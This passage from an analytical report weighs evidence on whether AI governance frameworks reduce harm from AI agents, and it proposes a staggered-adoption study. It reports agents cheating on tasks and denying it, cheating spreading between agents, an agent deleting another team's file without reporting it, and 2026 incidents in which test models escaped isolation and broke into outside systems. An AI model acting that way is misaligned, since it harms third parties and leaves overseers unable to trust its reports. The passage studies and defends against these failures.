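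A more basic limit is that the sample contains only failures, which isn't enough to calculate failure rates. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents from unmonitored systems and ten from monitored ones. If there are 1,000 systems of each kind, monitored systems fail a tenth as often. But if there are 10,000 unmonitored systems and 1,000 monitored ones, both kinds fail at the same rate of 1%.

The paper projects that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations monitored their systems as those in the group of 24 did. It presents this as an association and a reason to put monitoring first, not as a causal estimate. The projection is about compliance and doesn't address whether there would be less harm. The study does establish fairly well that the public record of an AI failure rarely contains what an outsider would need to judge how the system was governed.

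### Checking frameworks against lists of risks

Another approach is to identify the known risks a framework leaves out, rather than measure outcomes. Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues (2025) did this for the AI RMF and two European self-assessment tools in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. They identified 136 security concerns across the three and reported that the AI RMF does not address 69% of the risks they identified.

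As with a vendor's coverage percentage, the result depends on how the researcher divides the list of risks. A framework that addresses five of ten risks scores 50%. If the researcher splits one of the risks it doesn't address into six, the same framework scores five out of 15, or 33%, even though the actual risks haven't changed.

The answer also depends on what counts as addressing a risk. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that the main frameworks require organisations to assess risks without prescribing how. Depending on how strictly readers interpret such a general duty, they could say it covers every risk on any list or none of them.

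*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 research papers into a grid with seven layers of an agent system, such as memory and tools, and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Sorting by timescale also reveals that slow attacks, which take effect long after the attacker has gone, receive little attention, a gap that a list organised only by type of attack would hide.

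But Chu coded the papers alone, and with only 18 papers on defences for 28 cells, some empty cells were almost inevitable. The survey also left out most vendor reports and conference talks, where working defences may first appear. Gap analyses like these are useful for deciding what to add to a framework, but they don't show that filling a gap would prevent harm, because the risk the framework omits might hardly ever occur.

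### What individual safeguards achieve

The evidence on single safeguards is much better, because researchers can run the same agent with and without one. The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, with all 1,518 runs audited. With no warning, 37.1% of the apparently successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up the answer. The strictest instructions cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. This is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but the instructions increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form.

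How much harm a study finds also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for it. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a well-known set of such tasks. The two figures cover different models and count different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that audits its agents carelessly could easily report a much lower rate than one that audits them well.

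Stronger safeguards can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps untrusted text, such as an email from a stranger, from changing an agent's plan. The protected agent completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one, or about one in 12 fewer. That loss might be acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account but too large for one that books meeting rooms.

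Tests against fixed attacks also tend to overstate how well a safeguard works, since real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjusted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer models do better. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan in November 2026, participants broke through the safeguards of the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts, and those of the least resistant in 11.4%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. An attacker who keeps trying may still succeed at the 0.3% rate.

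Catching bad behaviour may not stop it from spreading when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

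An auditor would find that the reviewer worked as designed and that each rejection was logged. But the designer would also have had to keep rejected work hidden from the agents, which a requirement to "review outputs" doesn't include.

### Would a framework register the difference between models?

The choice of model may matter more than any of these safeguards. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

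| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores deserve little weight. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to come from one or two odd scenarios. However, the scenarios are tests, and nobody knows how well the rates predict behaviour in a real company.

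An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably not reflect the differences between these models. A certificate for Google's management system would be the same whichever of its three models a customer chose. A customer's own certificate might not change either if the customer switched from the best model in the table to the worst, as long as it documented the decision.

Other texts allow such a test but don't require it. An organisation that follows the AI RMF could include cheating among the risks it measures. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds they choose themselves. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because it requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate the risk of losing control of them. These providers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, however. A certification that includes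 repeated technical tests of agents, as AIUC-1 does, could detect the difference if the tests included ordinary tasks with a tempting shortcut.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The agents had not yet been released to customers, but the tests harmed outsiders, and the companies have published unusually detailed accounts.

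Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Anthropic had also announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January of that year from Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs. The certificate was probably still valid when the incidents happened. But the auditors could have confirmed that Anthropic had a process for working with outside evaluators without testing whether a particular evaluator's network was offline.

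In July, models at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to see what the models could do, and the guardrails in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. About 1,200 agents had been sharing messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

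*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reconstructs the warnings that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. By 26 May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring detected suspicious activity, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After a later outage, staff repaired the affected system and resumed testing without connecting the events. The break-in took place between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

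Anthropic's failure was simpler. A partner had built tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* acknowledges that the company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

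| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off on purpose | Certain safeguards, to measure ability | Safeguards against misuse for hacking, to measure ability |
| What failed | Isolation, and the response to early warnings | The check that the partner's tests were offline |
| How the company found out | Its own monitoring, after missed warnings | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
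| What changed | Wider monitoring, limits on internet access, a central incident process | Real-time monitoring, stronger isolation, new practices for outside evaluators |

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools and had temporarily paused some of its most advanced work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic also tightened its controls on training, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (2026).

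Nearly all of these changes would be familiar to a security assessor. SP 800-53 has long contained controls on network boundaries (SC-7), system monitoring (SI-4) and incident handling (IR-4), so a gap analysis of the catalogue would have found little missing. Both companies had versions of these controls, but they didn't cover the test environments well enough.

But a security catalogue might also have focused engineers on only half of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the break-in primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness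 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A better network boundary contains such a model but doesn't change what it tries to do.

These cases can't show whether frameworks reduce harm, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without their commitments. They also can't be compared with companies that disclosed nothing. Raftari notes that Google's Gemini entered three organisations' systems during an outside evaluation in May, and that Google reportedly didn't disclose this at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

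### Finding failures and preventing them

The best argument for frameworks is that they help companies find failures so they can fix them. Frameworks call for an inventory of systems, a named owner for each, logs, and a procedure for incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both needed these measures. Anthropic was able to find the January incident later because it had kept the transcripts. It missed the incident the first time because its inventory of sessions that might have had internet access was incomplete. At OpenAI, different people saw parts of the pattern weeks before the break-in, and a single owner with the authority to stop the tests might have connected them.

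Automated monitoring alone wouldn't fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A framework can make sure that someone receives those reports and knows what to do with them.

This argument is convincing about detection, but detection reduces harm only if companies act on what they find and can survive the first failure. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but the break-in still happened two weeks later.

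A sceptic can object that frameworks examine the organisation, while much of the risk lies in the model and the situation it faces. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that agents' compliance with rules can shift with the pressures around them, so a test at one point in time isn't enough where compliance matters. It concludes that choosing a model is itself a governance decision. A company could follow a framework faithfully and keep excellent records, yet still pick a model that cheats in most runs.

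Compliance can also make people overconfident. Suppose a framework cuts the harm per agent action by 30%, but managers feel reassured by the certificate and let agents take twice as many actions. Total harm then rises by 40%. The company may still be better off, because the agents also do twice as much useful work, but the people whose data the agents leak don't share that benefit. No published figures show how often this happens.

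The sceptic's case shows that frameworks are insufficient, which few people dispute. Showing that they are useless would require evidence that companies would keep inventories, logs and incident procedures without them. Large AI developers might, but a company with 40 employees and a new AI purchasing agent quite possibly wouldn't. Frameworks may therefore do the most good at small companies, about which the least evidence has been published.

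### A study that could settle some of this

A feasible study would stagger adoption. A large buyer could require 80 suppliers that use agents to adopt the same framework, in four groups of 20 that start three months apart. The buyer would draw lots for the order, because careful companies tend to volunteer first. No supplier would wait more than nine months, and the groups still waiting would serve as the comparison.

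Before the first group starts, and every three months afterwards, an outside team would run the same tests on a copy of each company's agent, with its real permissions, guardrails and approval rules but invented data. The team would record four things:

- **Harmful actions** per 100 runs, in ordinary tasks and in tasks with a tempting shortcut.
- **Legitimate tasks completed**, since a company could otherwise do well by blocking everything.
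- **Resistance to attackers** who have a fixed number of hours and may adapt.
- **Staged failures found**, meaning how many harmless, planted errors the company's staff notice, and how quickly.

The last measure directly tests the best argument for frameworks. It also does not rely on reported incidents, which were hard to interpret in the hospital studies.

The team should take its results from system records, because models may misreport what they did. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. The team should vary the wording of the tests between rounds, because companies might otherwise tune their agents to pass them. It should also run the bare models through the same tasks in each round. Otherwise,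 if a supplier releases a better model mid-study, the improvement would look like an effect of compliance.

To separate the effect of the technical safeguards from that of the rest of the framework, the study could first give half of the companies in each group only a short list of safeguards, with help to install them. The other half would adopt the whole framework, including the owners, reviews and audit. If both halves improved equally, the rest of the framework would have added little during the study.

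The number of companies matters more than the number of test runs. Suppose agents act harmfully in 10% of runs without the framework and the study needs to detect a fall to 7%. For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350 runs per group.

That assumes the runs are independent, but runs at the same company resemble each other because they share a set-up. With *m* runs per company and a correlation ρ between them, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many runs. For 100 runs per company and a correlation of 0.05, that is about six times as many, or roughly 80 companies in each group. A study of staggered adoption needs fewer companies because it also compares each one with its own earlier results, so 80 in total might be enough. If most of them used the same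 model, the results might not apply to other models.

A study of this size could detect a change in mistaken orders, leaked files or undiscovered errors, but it would be too small to show whether compliance prevents a disaster that happens once in ten years across the industry. For that, investigators would need to collect near misses from many companies over a long time, using a common definition, and record how much those companies used their agents.
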